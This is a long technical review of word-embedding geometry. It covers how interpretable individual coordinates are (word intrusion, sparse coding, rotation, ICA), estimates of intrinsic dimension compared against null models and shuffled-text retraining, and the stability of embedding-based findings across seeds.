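*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) gives the example "naval", "industrial", "technological", "marine" and "identity", where "identity" is the intruder, the word that doesn't belong. A random guess among the five words would be right 20% of the time.

A coordinate can pass this test without having a single meaning, for example if its top four words are card games and the next fifty are unrelated. The test also leaves out the words at the coordinate's negative end. It doesn't detect redundancy either, so ten coordinates about card games would all pass. People can also agree on the intruder without agreeing on what the other words have in common.

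Human judges are expensive, so Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, replaced them with a distance ratio:

average distance from the intruder to the top words / average distance among the top words

The distance is 1 minus the cosine. If the top words have an average cosine of 0.5 with one another and 0.2 with the intruder, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. A ratio of 1 means the intruder doesn't stand out. No people took part in this evaluation, although the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes it as grounded in human judgement. The ratio is calculated from the word vectors themselves, so top words that are close together only because of a flaw in the embedding would still get a good score.

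Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, kept human judgement but collected it in advance. They compiled 110 categories, such as metals and cooking, with 6,559 words in total. For a category of n words, a coordinate scores

100 × (number of category words among the coordinate's top 5n words) / n

For a category of 20 words, the program takes the 100 words with the highest values on the coordinate. If 8 of the category's 20 words are among them, the score is 40. The program repeats this for the lowest values and for every category, and the coordinate's final score is the highest of these results.

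A coordinate can score well only if it matches a category on the list. Şenel and colleagues left out word lists that shared only a part of speech, so a coordinate for grammatical words like "that", "which" and "when" would have little to match. Scores rose when they increased the number of categories from 30 to 110. A coordinate can also score well by chance, since it has 220 possible matches and one stray word adds five points to the score for a 20-word category. They therefore scored random vectors too, and 300-dimensional GloVe vectors scored barely higher.

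Some GloVe coordinates were less mixed than others. A separate analysis measured how far the words of each category stood apart from the rest of the vocabulary. Coordinate 2 mostly separated the sciences, coordinate 45 separated housing, rooms and sciences, and coordinate 6 weakly separated many categories. So a user may find a raw coordinate with a recognisable theme, but the average score gives no reason to expect one.

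### Sparse vectors with more coordinates

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell's remedy was non-negative sparse embedding. It factorises a table of word-context associations, much as SVD does, but keeps word coordinates non-negative and pushes most of them to exactly zero. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) explains that this should help because people describe things by a few properties that are present. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its erratic weather and large bridges, but not its lack of a Statue of Liberty.

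Sparsity also makes some rotations better than others. A common way to get zeros is to penalise the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. For "horse" and "tiger", this sum is 6 in the original version and 5.66 after the 45-degree turn. It is lowest, at 5.37, when an axis runs through one of the two words. With this penalty, the value of the training objective depends on the choice of axes.

Faruqui and colleagues applied the idea to finished vectors, so they didn't need the corpus. They minimised

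Σ ‖xᵢ − D aᵢ‖² + λ Σ ‖aᵢ‖₁ + τ ‖D‖²

Here xᵢ is a word's original vector, D is a set of directions in the original space, and aᵢ holds the word's new coordinates, one for each direction. The first term keeps the new description accurate. The second is the penalty on absolute values, and the third stops the program from lowering that penalty just by making the directions longer and the coordinates smaller.

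They lengthened GloVe and skip-gram vectors from 300 coordinates to 3,000, and two other sets from 50 to 500 and from 48 to 960. Across all four sets, three judges found the intruder 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones. The average score on SimLex999 and six classification tasks rose from 71.0 to 75.2, though skip-gram's SimLex999 score fell from 43.6 to 41.7. In another version, they made the coordinates non-negative and then replaced every non-zero value with 1. This raised the average by a further 0.6 points, which suggests that for these tasks, which coordinates were non-zero mattered more than how large they were.

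Individual coordinates in the new vectors are easier to read, but the full description of a word is not much shorter. In the GloVe version, 91% of the 3,000 coordinates are zero, which leaves about 270 nonzero coordinates for each word, nearly as many as before.

SPINE uses a neural network with a middle layer of 1,000 units. The network receives a 300-dimensional word vector with some random noise, computes 1,000 values between 0 and 1, and tries to reproduce the original vector from them. The 1,000 values are the word's new coordinates. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus two penalties:

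- **Average use.** A coordinate incurs a cost if its average over the vocabulary exceeds 0.15.
- **Intermediate values.** Each value z adds z(1 − z), which is zero only if z is 0 or 1. Without this penalty, a coordinate could meet the first target with a value of 0.15 for every word, which would distinguish nothing.

Subramanian and colleagues gave 300 coordinates from each set to paid online workers, with three workers per question and the majority answer counting. They also tested Faruqui and colleagues' method at 1,000 coordinates. The table shows how often the workers found the intruder:

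| Starting vectors | Original, 300 coordinates | Faruqui and colleagues' method, 1,000 | SPINE, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23.0% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| word2vec | 26.1% | 41.8% | 74.8% |

The figures in the first two columns are far below the 57% and 71% in Faruqui and colleagues' own test. One likely reason is that their test used only the 25 coordinates with the highest variance in each set, while Subramanian and colleagues drew theirs at random from the 1,000 new ones. The comparison also favours SPINE. Subramanian and colleagues chose its settings to make the top words coherent, but they ran the older method with its recommended settings, which Faruqui and colleagues had chosen for word similarity.

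SPINE's effect on other tests was mixed. Accuracy at classifying questions rose from 82.8% to 88.2% with GloVe and from 88.4% to 92.4% with word2vec, but the WordSim353 score fell from 66.8 to 64.8 with GloVe and from 68.4 to 62.8 with word2vec. Using 2,000 or more coordinates made them easier to interpret, but programs that used the vectors performed much worse. Using 500 made them harder to interpret. If every word had its own coordinate, anyone could name the coordinates, but all words would be equally unrelated.

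Another option is to choose the names first. *Word Equations* (2020) writes each vector as a weighted sum of the vectors of other words and of grammatical features. "Carbon" is 0.79 × nitrogen − 0.38 × capitalisation + 0.3 × fossil, plus smaller terms. The equation for "reefs" includes islands, rocks and oysters, but also −0.025 × demon. Terms this small probably only reduce the error left by the larger ones, so even a clearly named coordinate can have a meaningless value.

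### Rotation without extra coordinates

Park and colleagues looked for better axes in the existing space, with a technique psychologists use to interpret questionnaires. It searches for a rotation with "simple structure", where each word has few large coordinates and each coordinate is large for few words. The measure of complexity has two parts:

(1 − κ) Σ (products of squared coordinates within each word) + κ Σ (products of squared values within each coordinate)

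The first part is zero for a word with a single non-zero coordinate. For "horse" and "tiger" it is 16 in the original version and 9 after the 45-degree turn, the lowest value any rotation can reach. The penalty on absolute values was lowest for a different rotation, with an axis through one of the words. Two reasonable definitions of simplicity can therefore produce different axes for the same words, and so different names for those axes.

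Park and colleagues tested several values of κ on 300-dimensional vectors from the English Wikipedia. They also tried oblique transformations, which allow the new axes to meet at angles other than 90 degrees. These are the results for skip-gram, with the settings that gave the highest distance ratio in each group:

| Vectors | Coordinates | Distance ratio | SimLex999 | Analogies (meaning) | Analogies (grammar) |
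|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 1.26 | 0.374 | 66.8% | 65.2% |
| Rotated | 300 | 1.60 | 0.374 | 66.8% | 65.2% |
| Oblique | 300 | 1.40 | 0.422 | 67.3% | 62.4% |
| Faruqui and colleagues' method | 3,000 | 1.09 | 0.390 | 64.0% | 59.4% |

Rotation raised the distance ratio without adding coordinates or changing any score based on cosines. For GloVe, the best rotation raised it from 1.10 to 1.29. One of the original skip-gram coordinates had the top words "householder", "asked", "indicted", "there" and "ethnic". After rotation, one coordinate had "paintings", "portraits", "painting", "drawings" and "painter".

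The last row of the table conflicts with the human tests, in which Faruqui and colleagues' sparse vectors beat the originals. The distance ratio fairly compares vectors before and after a rotation, because rotation preserves the distances between words and changes only the choice of top words. Making vectors sparse changes the distances too. Two words with few non-zero coordinates in common are far apart whatever they mean, which may push the ratio towards 1. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rotation finds more coherent groups of top words, but it doesn't show that people would find rotated coordinates easier to read than sparse ones.

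The two ends of a rotated coordinate aren't always opposites. One coordinate had "years", "month", "weeks" and "days" at the positive end and "many", "several" and "ago" at the negative end, which are words that occur together, as in "many years". A label such as "time" would suit the positive end, but a low value wouldn't mean that a word has nothing to do with time. Choosing whichever end had the larger values raised the best distance ratio from 1.60 to 2.44.

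According to Şenel and colleagues, *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* proves that rotation can't increase the total interpretability of an embedding, only redistribute it among the coordinates. This applies to measures that count every word. One such measure scores a coordinate by multiplying two words' values on it by the words' inner product, then summing over all pairs. The scores of all coordinates add up to Σ (vᵢ · vⱼ)², which rotation doesn't change. The distance ratio uses only each coordinate's top five words, so a rotation can raise it on every coordinate at once. It can give each coordinate a clear set of top words while leaving the rest of the ranking as mixed as before.

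### Independent components

Rotation can find meaningful axes only if the cloud of word vectors looks different from different sides. A cloud with a normal (bell-curve) distribution and equal variance in every direction looks the same from every side, so no rotation is better than another. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) argues that sparsity solves this problem. If each item has only a few large coordinates, the cloud has spikes along certain axes, which determine the rotation.

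Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for those spikes. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied it in two steps:

1. Whiten the vectors, which means subtracting the average vector, applying PCA and rescaling every component to the same variance.
2. Rotate the result until the values on each coordinate are as far from a bell curve as possible.

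The second step works because a mixture of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, so a coordinate whose values are far from normally distributed is less likely to be a mixture. Raw coordinates look like mixtures by this standard. Şenel and colleagues could not distinguish 255 of their 300 GloVe coordinates from a normal distribution.

In 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors trained on Text8, ICA found one coordinate for cars and another for Italian things, and "ferrari" has a high value on both. "Kurosawa", the film director's name, has a high value on the coordinates for film and for Japanese things. The vectors still had 300 coordinates after ICA. ICA's distance ratio was 1.57, compared with 1.26 for varimax (one of the simple-structure rotations), 1.13 for PCA and 1.04 for whitening that stays close to the original coordinates. These figures don't show whether ICA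 is better than Park and colleagues' best rotation, because the corpora differ and whitening changes the distances between words.

Unlike pure rotation, whitening also gives noise in the weak components more influence, as setting α to 0 does in the SVD recipe.

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested whether a few coordinates are enough for each word by keeping only the word's k largest coordinates and setting the rest to zero. ICA had the best average scores on analogies and word similarity among the methods they compared. This is a more practical test of legibility than word intrusion, since it measures whether the coordinates a person would read first contain most of the information.

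They also applied ICA separately to fastText vectors for several languages and found coordinates with matching themes, such as first names, ships and plants. After matching the coordinates of two languages, they translated English words by finding the nearest vector in the other language. This gave the right word 19.5% of the time on average over five languages, compared with 0.9% for PCA. A mapping learned directly from translation pairs reached 84.7%, so the match between ICA coordinates is far from complete. But ICA still reached 18.6% when they first rotated and rescaled each language's vectors at random, so it finds nearly the same axes even when the raw coordinates change.

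### Naming a direction

Someone interested in a particular property, such as size, doesn't need a coordinate for it. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, drew a line from words for "small" to words for "large" and measured how far along it each animal's vector lies:

score(horse) = v(horse) · (v(large) − v(small))

The formula uses only inner products, so rotating the embeddings doesn't change its result. The nine lines from each of "small", "little" and "tiny" to each of "large", "big" and "huge" were averaged to reduce dependence on the choice of words.

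They tested 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals by size or cities by cost, using 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. For each combination, 25 people rated the items from 0 to 100. The median correlation between the projections and the average ratings was 0.47, with a range from −0.15 for cities by cost to 0.94 for first names by gender. The correlations fall short of 1 partly because the raters disagreed with one another. The median correlation between their ratings was 0.76.

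Both ends of the line matter. When Grand and colleagues projected words onto only the "large" end, or its equivalent for other properties, the median correlation fell to 0.18, and with only the "small" end it was 0. The vectors for "large" and "small" have much in common, and subtracting one from the other removes the part they share.

The nine lines for a property agreed only loosely. On average, each had a cosine of 0.53 with the mean of the other eight, compared with 0.10 for lines from different properties. Some of that agreement arises only because the lines share endpoints. Six vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, with three at each end, would still give 0.43. A line from a single pair of opposites is therefore a poor measure of a property. Any line will rank any set of words, so a user has to compare the ranking with some human ratings before trusting the line's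 name.

### More directions than dimensions

The single vector of a word with several senses poses a different problem. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, proposed that it is a weighted sum:

v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(tie, clothing) + α₂ v(tie, drawn match) + …

In their model of how text is generated, each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense. Suppose three quarters of the uses of "bank" concern money and one quarter concern rivers, and the two sense vectors are equally long and at right angles. The vector for "bank" then has a cosine of 0.95 with the money sense and 0.32 with the river sense. A sense that accounts for only a few per cent of a word's uses would be hard to tell from noise.

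To test the formula, Arora and colleagues replaced pairs of unrelated words in Wikipedia with a single made-up word, so that they knew both of its "senses". They trained a vector for each made-up word and compared it with the sum the formula predicted. With 10 such pairs, the average cosine was 0.91 for GloVe. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still 0.77.

Separating the senses of real words is harder, because a vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues solved this by making all words share one set of directions, which they call atoms of discourse. They used about 2,000 atoms in a 300-dimensional space and represented each word with at most five of them. The space has room for that many directions, as the calculation for Google's 3 million entries showed.

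For "tie", the words nearest to the five atoms include "trousers", "teams", "goalless", "wires" and "operatic". The first four match senses of "tie" related to clothing, competitions, drawn matches and cables, but the fifth is a mistake. Arora and colleagues report that the last one or two atoms of a word are often wrong. They limited the number to five because the weights shrink with each further atom and soon become too small to be meaningful.

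In Arora and colleagues' "police lineup" test, a program is given a word and 20 possible senses, each described by eight related words, and has to pick out the word's true senses. When it chose four senses per word, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses, about as good as non-native English speakers. When the program used 300-dimensional non-negative sparse embeddings instead of Arora and colleagues' vectors, these figures were 25 and 28 percentage points lower.

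Faruqui and colleagues use sparse coding to make individual coordinates readable, but a GloVe word in their version has about 270 active coordinates, too many to read through. Arora and colleagues also use sparse coding, but they describe each word with only five atoms. A person can check that description, though it reproduces the original vector less exactly.

### Names that come too easily

People are good at finding a theme in any short list, as the two sets of labels for "horse" and "tiger" show. Some of the 300 coordinates will also have top words that seem coherent by luck. Printing the five clearest coordinates therefore gives little evidence that people could name the other 295.

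Word intrusion offers some protection against invented labels, because the judges can be wrong. In Subramanian and colleagues' study, workers found the intruder for 23.0% of the original GloVe coordinates. Guessing would average 20%, and with 300 questions the result would typically vary by 2.3 points, so 23.0% is hardly evidence of any meaning. Most labels for those coordinates would be invented. The 68% and 75% for SPINE are far too high to be luck, but they still leave many coordinates without a clear theme, and all three workers agreed on fewer than half of the questions.

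Arora and colleagues discarded around 100 atoms because the atoms either applied to many words or had no words close to them, but anyone who had to label every atom would have found names for those too.

Three checks make a label more credible:

1. Write the label after seeing only the top ten words, then give it to someone else and ask which of a new set of words should score high. This tests the part of the ranking that word intrusion ignores.
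2. Train the embedding again with a different random seed, repeat the rotation or sparse coding, and look for the same coordinate. Arora and colleagues did something similar by rerunning their sparse coding on the same vectors, and a large fraction of the atoms came back almost unchanged.
3. Mix in coordinates from a randomly rotated copy of the embedding, without telling the people who write the labels. The copy has exactly the same similarities between words, so if they name its coordinates just as confidently, their labels for the others deserve little trust.

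## Measuring how many dimensions the vectors use

A table can store more numbers per word than are necessary to describe its vectors. If the third of three coordinates were always the sum of the first two, all the vectors would lie in a plane, and two numbers per word would describe them completely. The stored dimension would be 3, but the vectors would vary in only two directions. Rotating the axes can change what a coordinate represents, but it doesn't change this count, because the vectors still lie in a plane.

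Real word vectors vary at least slightly in every direction, so an exact count of the dimensions they use equals the stored dimension. Researchers therefore use less strict measures, which can give values as different as 26 and 224 for the same 300-dimensional table.

### Counting directions by variance

The participation ratio starts from the variances of the principal components, λ₁, λ₂ and so on:

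(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If D components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is exactly D. The 95%-variance count is the smallest number of components that together hold 95% of the variance. Here are both measures for two short spectra with the same total:

| Variances | Participation ratio | 95%-variance count |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 256 / 64 = 4 | 4 |
| 13, 1, 1, 1 | 256 / 172 = 1.5 | 4 |

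In the second spectrum, one component dominates, which lowers the participation ratio to 1.5. The 95%-variance count is still 4, because the first three components hold only 94% of the variance. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) notes that when the participation ratio is 10, for example, the ten strongest components typically hold 70 to 80% of the variance.

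In *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry*, Quigley (2026) calculated both measures for 2,000 words from each of two 300-dimensional tables. The participation ratio was 124 for GloVe and 178 for Google's word2vec vectors, and the 95%-variance count was 224 for GloVe and 256 for word2vec.

Small samples lower the participation ratio. For a sample of P words with all their coordinates, the formula derived by Chun and colleagues reduces to approximately

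1 / (measured ratio) = 1/P + 1 / (true ratio)

A measured ratio of 124 from 2,000 words therefore suggests a true ratio of about 132. With 100 words from the same table, the measured ratio would be about 57.

### Estimating dimension from nearest neighbours

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying among the data points. Doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within that distance on a line, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by 2^m in m dimensions. In high dimensions, most of a point's neighbours are therefore at nearly the same distance from it.

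Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, turned this into a formula. If T_j is the distance from a point to its jth nearest neighbour, the estimate at that point is

m = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ log(T_k / T_j) ]⁻¹, summed over j from 1 to k − 1

With k = 3, distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 give an estimate of 2.2, while distances of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 give 6.1. Averaging these estimates over all points gives the estimate for the whole cloud.

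The nearest-neighbour estimate measures something different from the participation ratio. For example, if the coordinates of a five-dimensional normal distribution each have variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the principal components have variances of 3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the participation ratio is 2.5. The nearest-neighbour estimate stays near 5 because the distribution is stretched but still fills five dimensions. Levina and Bickel found that their estimate falls only when the correlation is very close to 1.

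They also found that the estimate is too low for high-dimensional data, which they say is true of all such estimators. The formula assumes that many points lie close to each other, which would take an enormous sample in high dimensions. For example, in *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings*, Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki (2025) used k = 5 and got an estimate of 130 for 100,000 random points that varied equally in all 300 dimensions.

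For 300-dimensional word vectors, they got 24.8 for both GloVe and word2vec and 13.2 for fastText, and concluded that most of the stored dimensions are redundant. But random points with equal variance in all directions are a poor comparison, because word vectors vary more in some directions than in others. This alone could explain part of the gap between 25 and 130.

Other local measures depend on their settings too. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) applies PCA to a word's 1,200 nearest neighbours and counts the components needed to explain 95% of their variance. The counts change with the number of neighbours and the percentage, so the study relies only on which words have higher counts.

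### Cones and hubs

Uneven spread is called anisotropy, which can mean either that the vectors vary more in some directions than in others or that their average is a large vector. The vectors (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1) lie in a narrow cone, and every pair has a cosine of at least 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0, 0), leaves vectors that spread evenly in two directions and have a participation ratio of 2.

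Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that skip-gram produces a cone like this. In the 50-dimensional vectors they trained on Text8, the word vectors all point in roughly the same direction, and the context vectors point the opposite way. Mimno and Thompson attribute this to the random pairs used in training. At the start, each random pair pushes its word and context vectors apart about as strongly as a real pair pulls its vectors together, and there are several random pairs for every real one.

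The formula for skip-gram's ideal inner products fits this explanation. With five random pairs per real pair, two words that co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts should have an inner product of −log 5, or about −1.6. Most word vectors therefore have to point away from most context vectors.

In Mimno and Thompson's experiments, the word vectors' average inner product with their mean rose steadily as the number of random pairs increased from 1 to 15, with ten runs for each number. Increasing the dimension from 100 to 500 had a much smaller effect, and GloVe vectors showed no such cone. Subtracting the average vector from the skip-gram vectors lowered the SimLex999 score from 0.283 to 0.271 and raised the MEN score from 0.556 to 0.575, so the cone made little difference to either test. The cone also doesn't show that the vectors use few dimensions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the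 Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that the participation ratio of centred vectors ignores their shared average direction.

A hub is a point that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, drew 10,000 random points from a normal distribution and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of another point. The average count is always five, but the counts were more lopsided in higher dimensions. Their skewness (zero for a symmetric distribution) was 0.1 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. This happens partly because distances become more alike. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with random points in 300 dimensions, where most distances are around 25 and none are below 20. So a word can be a hub without having an especially broad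 meaning.

Hubs can also distort estimates of dimension. Two vectors of length 1 at right angles are 1.41 apart, but a very short vector is only about 1 away from both. If a table contains a few hundred very short vectors, they become the nearest neighbours of almost every word, all at nearly the same distance, and the formula then gives too high a dimension.

*A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) examines the tables of fixed vectors that language models use for their input. Kataiwa and colleagues had reported that the intrinsic dimension of these tables rises from 27 to 122 between the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters. Quemy found that the short vectors caused this increase. After removing the shortest tenth of the vectors, or scaling all vectors to length 1, Quemy got estimates between about 10 and 17 at every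 model size.

### A null model with the same covariance

Random points can also have hubs and low estimates, so Quigley compared the word vectors with a null model, a set of random points drawn from a normal distribution with the same average and covariance. These points have the same strong and weak directions as the word vectors but none of the finer structure, such as groups of related words.

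The GloVe vectors were Carlson and colleagues' web-text set, and the word2vec vectors were Google's. From the 100,000 most frequent words in each table, Quigley drew 2,000 spread evenly over ten frequency bands, scaled their vectors to length 1, and used 20 neighbours for the local estimate. The null figures are averages over ten random draws:

| Measure | GloVe | Null model | word2vec | Null model |
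|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local dimension (Levina–Bickel) | 25.9 | 60.6 | 27.2 | 71.3 |
| Correlation dimension | 17.1 | 26.3 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| Curvature | 0.167 | 0.075 | 0.134 | 0.052 |
| Tree-likeness (0 for a tree) | 0.095 | 0.107 | 0.086 | 0.100 |
| Most links to one word | 257 | 195 | 113 | 83 |

The null models fill all 300 dimensions, but their local estimates are only 61 and 71. The estimates for the word vectors are lower still, by more than 100 times the standard deviation between draws, so uneven variance can't explain why they are so low. A word's close neighbours lie in fewer directions than they would in a random cloud of the same overall shape.

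A few tight clusters could have caused this, so Quigley removed the densest ones and measured again. Many of these clusters came from document layout more than from meaning. In the word2vec table they included sports rosters, news boilerplate and the cities where news reports are filed, and in GloVe two of the three consisted of decimal numbers. Removing the clusters changed the local estimates by less than 0.6.

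### Retraining on shuffled text

The null model shows that there is structure but not where it comes from. Word frequencies or the training method could produce it without any help from meaning. Quigley therefore trained skip-gram and GloVe on 500 million tokens of Wikipedia, and then on three copies of that text with the tokens shuffled within blocks of 100 million. Every word keeps its frequency but loses its usual neighbours. Each trained model has its own null model:

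| Measure | Model | Real text | Null model | Shuffled text | Null model | Share of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local dimension | Skip-gram | 27.2 | 61.0 | 71.1 | 75.6 | 13% |
| Local dimension | GloVe | 32.1 | 53.7 | 42.2 | 38.2 | None |
| Correlation dimension | Skip-gram | 24.6 | 31.9 | 22.7 | 32.1 | 129% |
| Correlation dimension | GloVe | 24.4 | 28.1 | 6.0 | 10.5 | 119% |
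| Curvature | Skip-gram | 0.158 | 0.057 | 0.175 | 0.082 | 91% |
| Curvature | GloVe | 0.105 | 0.063 | 0.118 | 0.156 | None |

With real text, the local dimension of skip-gram vectors is 33.8 lower than that of their null model. With shuffled text, the gap shrinks to 4.6 for skip-gram, or 13% as large, and disappears for GloVe. Most of the gap therefore comes from which words occur together.

The correlation dimension measures how quickly the number of word pairs within a given distance grows with that distance. Quigley calculated it over distances that include up to half of all pairs, so it describes the cloud of vectors as a whole. By this measure, the gap was slightly larger after shuffling. By a second global measure, based on how many words lie within a growing radius, the gap after shuffling was 87 to 88% of its original size. Word frequencies and training settings are enough to produce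 most of the gap found by these global measures.

The 13% applies only to vectors scaled to length 1. With their original lengths, the shuffled skip-gram vectors kept 73% of the gap in local dimension, while the GloVe vectors again kept none. For skip-gram, the conclusion about co-occurrence therefore holds only when vector length is ignored, as it is in cosine similarity.

The evidence is also limited to one slice of Wikipedia, with one model per method on the real text and three shuffled copies. Quigley couldn't retrain the published GloVe and word2vec vectors, so the only reason to apply the explanation to them is that the Wikipedia models have similar gaps. The comparison between skip-gram and GloVe is loose because the two differed in window size and number of passes.

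The shuffled models also show that using more directions isn't necessarily better. Skip-gram's participation ratio rose from 127 with real text to 256 with shuffled text, although the shuffled text contains almost no information about meaning. In shuffled text, all word pairs occur together about as often as chance predicts, so skip-gram has little to learn beyond a constant, and random variation probably fills the remaining directions. GloVe's ratio fell from 96 to 11 because the co-occurrence counts in shuffled text depend only on how frequent the two words are.

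### Tree-likeness and curvature

A table whose words form a hierarchy might be better suited to hyperbolic space, which can store trees in few dimensions. One test of how closely distances resemble those in a tree takes four points and splits them into two pairs in each of the three possible ways. For each split, it adds the distance within one pair to the distance within the other. In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal. The corners of a square with sides of length 1 give sums of 2, 2 and 2.83. Half the difference between the two largest sums is 0.41, and dividing that by the largest distance between any two corners, 1.41, gives 0.29.

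Quigley took the highest result from 50,000 random sets of four words. The ratios were 0.095 for GloVe and 0.086 for word2vec, at most two standard deviations from the 0.107 and 0.100 of null models that contain no hierarchy. They therefore aren't evidence of a hierarchy, although other researchers have taken low ratios as evidence that data suit hyperbolic space. With the vectors' original lengths, GloVe's ratio was 0.047, far below its null model's 0.097. Shuffled text reproduced this effect in full for both training methods, so it isn't evidence of a hierarchy of meanings either. The ratios for the published vectors were slightly below the null average in every sample of words, so a weak tendency towards trees is possible, but testing for it would take many more samples.

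The curvature measure (Ollivier–Ricci curvature) describes how much the neighbourhoods of nearby words overlap. Quigley linked each word to its 15 nearest neighbours and gave it one unit of sand, half on the word itself and half spread over those neighbours. The curvature between two linked words is

1 − (average distance the sand must move to turn one pile into the other) / (distance between the words)

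If two words have exactly the same neighbours, only the half of the probability mass on the words themselves has to move, so the curvature is 0.5. Both published tables had more than twice the curvature of their null models.

For skip-gram, however, the shuffled text reproduced 91% of the excess. Neighbourhoods in the shuffled models overlap because they contain the same few hubs. The most connected word had about 900 links, compared with 74 in the model trained on real text. The real text produced almost the same excess without such hubs, so its cause is still unknown. GloVe's excess did disappear with shuffling, but the shuffled vectors were so different in shape that Quigley treats this as weaker evidence that the excess comes from co-occurrence.

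Two samples of words from the same table differed in curvature by three of the null model's standard deviations, so Quigley treats any difference of less than about seven standard deviations as provisional. The published tables differ from their null models by far more than that in both local dimension and curvature.

### What an estimate of 26 says about the right dimension

An estimated intrinsic dimension of 26 doesn't mean that 26 coordinates are enough. The estimator gives 61 to 71 for the null models, whose clouds fill 300 dimensions, so it greatly underestimates their dimension. Multiplying 26 by 300/61 wouldn't correct the estimate, because the size of the error depends on the shape of the cloud.

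Even a correct estimate could be far below the number of coordinates required. *Formal concept analysis for evaluating intrinsic dimension of a natural language* (2023) gives the example of a sphere. Latitude and longitude identify any point on its surface, so the surface is two-dimensional, but it doesn't fit in a plane without distortion. The difference can be much larger. The points

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 13t, sin 13t)

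form a single closed curve, with an intrinsic dimension of 1. Yet the curve varies equally in 26 directions, and its participation ratio is 26. PCA can't store it in fewer than 26 coordinates without losing part of it. A program could store only t and calculate the rest, but cosine similarity and vector arithmetic need the full coordinates.

Results for shorter vectors confirm that 26 dimensions are too few. Carlson and colleagues' scores kept rising up to 300 dimensions, and Loganathan and colleagues' skip-gram vectors lost most of their nearest neighbours when cut to 50 dimensions. The 224 and 256 dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance aren't recommended sizes either, because some of that variance is noise and variance doesn't measure usefulness.

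Kataiwa and colleagues tried to use the estimate to choose a size. They fine-tuned the input table of a Pythia model, whose estimated dimension was 25, and restricted the changes to a set number of independent directions. The model performed clearly worse when that number was below 25. But Quemy's correction lowers the estimate for the same table to about 10, so the match between the original estimate and the point where performance dropped may be a coincidence.

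The estimate is more useful for comparing tables, provided the number of words and neighbours is the same for each. In Quigley's tests on random points with no structure, reducing the sample from 2,000 points to 50 cut the estimate from 64 to 32. Each table needs its own null model. Quemy recommends repeating the measurement with all vectors scaled to length 1. If the two results differ widely, a hub of short vectors may be distorting the first.

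## Checking whether a finding depends on the chosen dimension

Some researchers train word vectors to learn about the people who wrote the text. They may want to know what a newspaper associates with immigration, how a word's meaning has changed, or whether two regions use it differently. For example, *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2018) lists the words nearest to "marijuana" in sports articles from the *New York Times*. They include "testing", "steroid" and "suspensions", which suggests that sports reporters treat the drug as a disciplinary matter. But if retraining the model changes the list, the original list may have depended more on that training run than on how the reporters write about the drug.

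Before checking a finding, one should write it down as something to compute, such as whether "nuclear" is closer than "coal" to "danger", or where a word falls on a line from "small" to "large". Then there are five steps:

1. Retrain the model on the same text with about ten random seeds.
2. Retrain it on random samples of the documents.
3. Repeat the sampling at several dimensions, such as 50, 100, 200 and 300.
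4. Recompute the result with another measure of similarity.
5. Report how much the result varied over all these runs, not a map from one of them.

### New seeds

Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, measured stability as the share of a word's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. They trained skip-gram three times on arts coverage from the *New York Times*, changing only the random starting values. On average, two of these models shared four of the ten words nearest to "international". Only "metropolitan" and "national" were among the ten nearest in all three models.

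To find the causes, they measured this overlap for 2,521 words, using seven collections of text, three training methods and five dimensions from 50 to 800. They then fitted a regression to predict the overlap, and it explained 30% of the variation. GloVe was the most stable method, and skip-gram was much less stable. Models trained on the same kind of text shared more neighbours than models trained on different kinds. Numerals kept 47% of their neighbours on average and nouns 30%. A word's frequency explained less than 1% of the variation on its own, so common words don't necessarily have stable neighbours.

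Dimension isn't among the features with the largest weights in this regression, but it may still matter. A weight is how much the prediction changes when a feature increases by one unit. If dimension entered the regression unscaled, a weight of only 0.01 would change the prediction by 7.5 between 50 and 800 dimensions, while the largest weight on the list is 1.52. Wendlandt and colleagues call the weights difficult to interpret because the features have different ranges.

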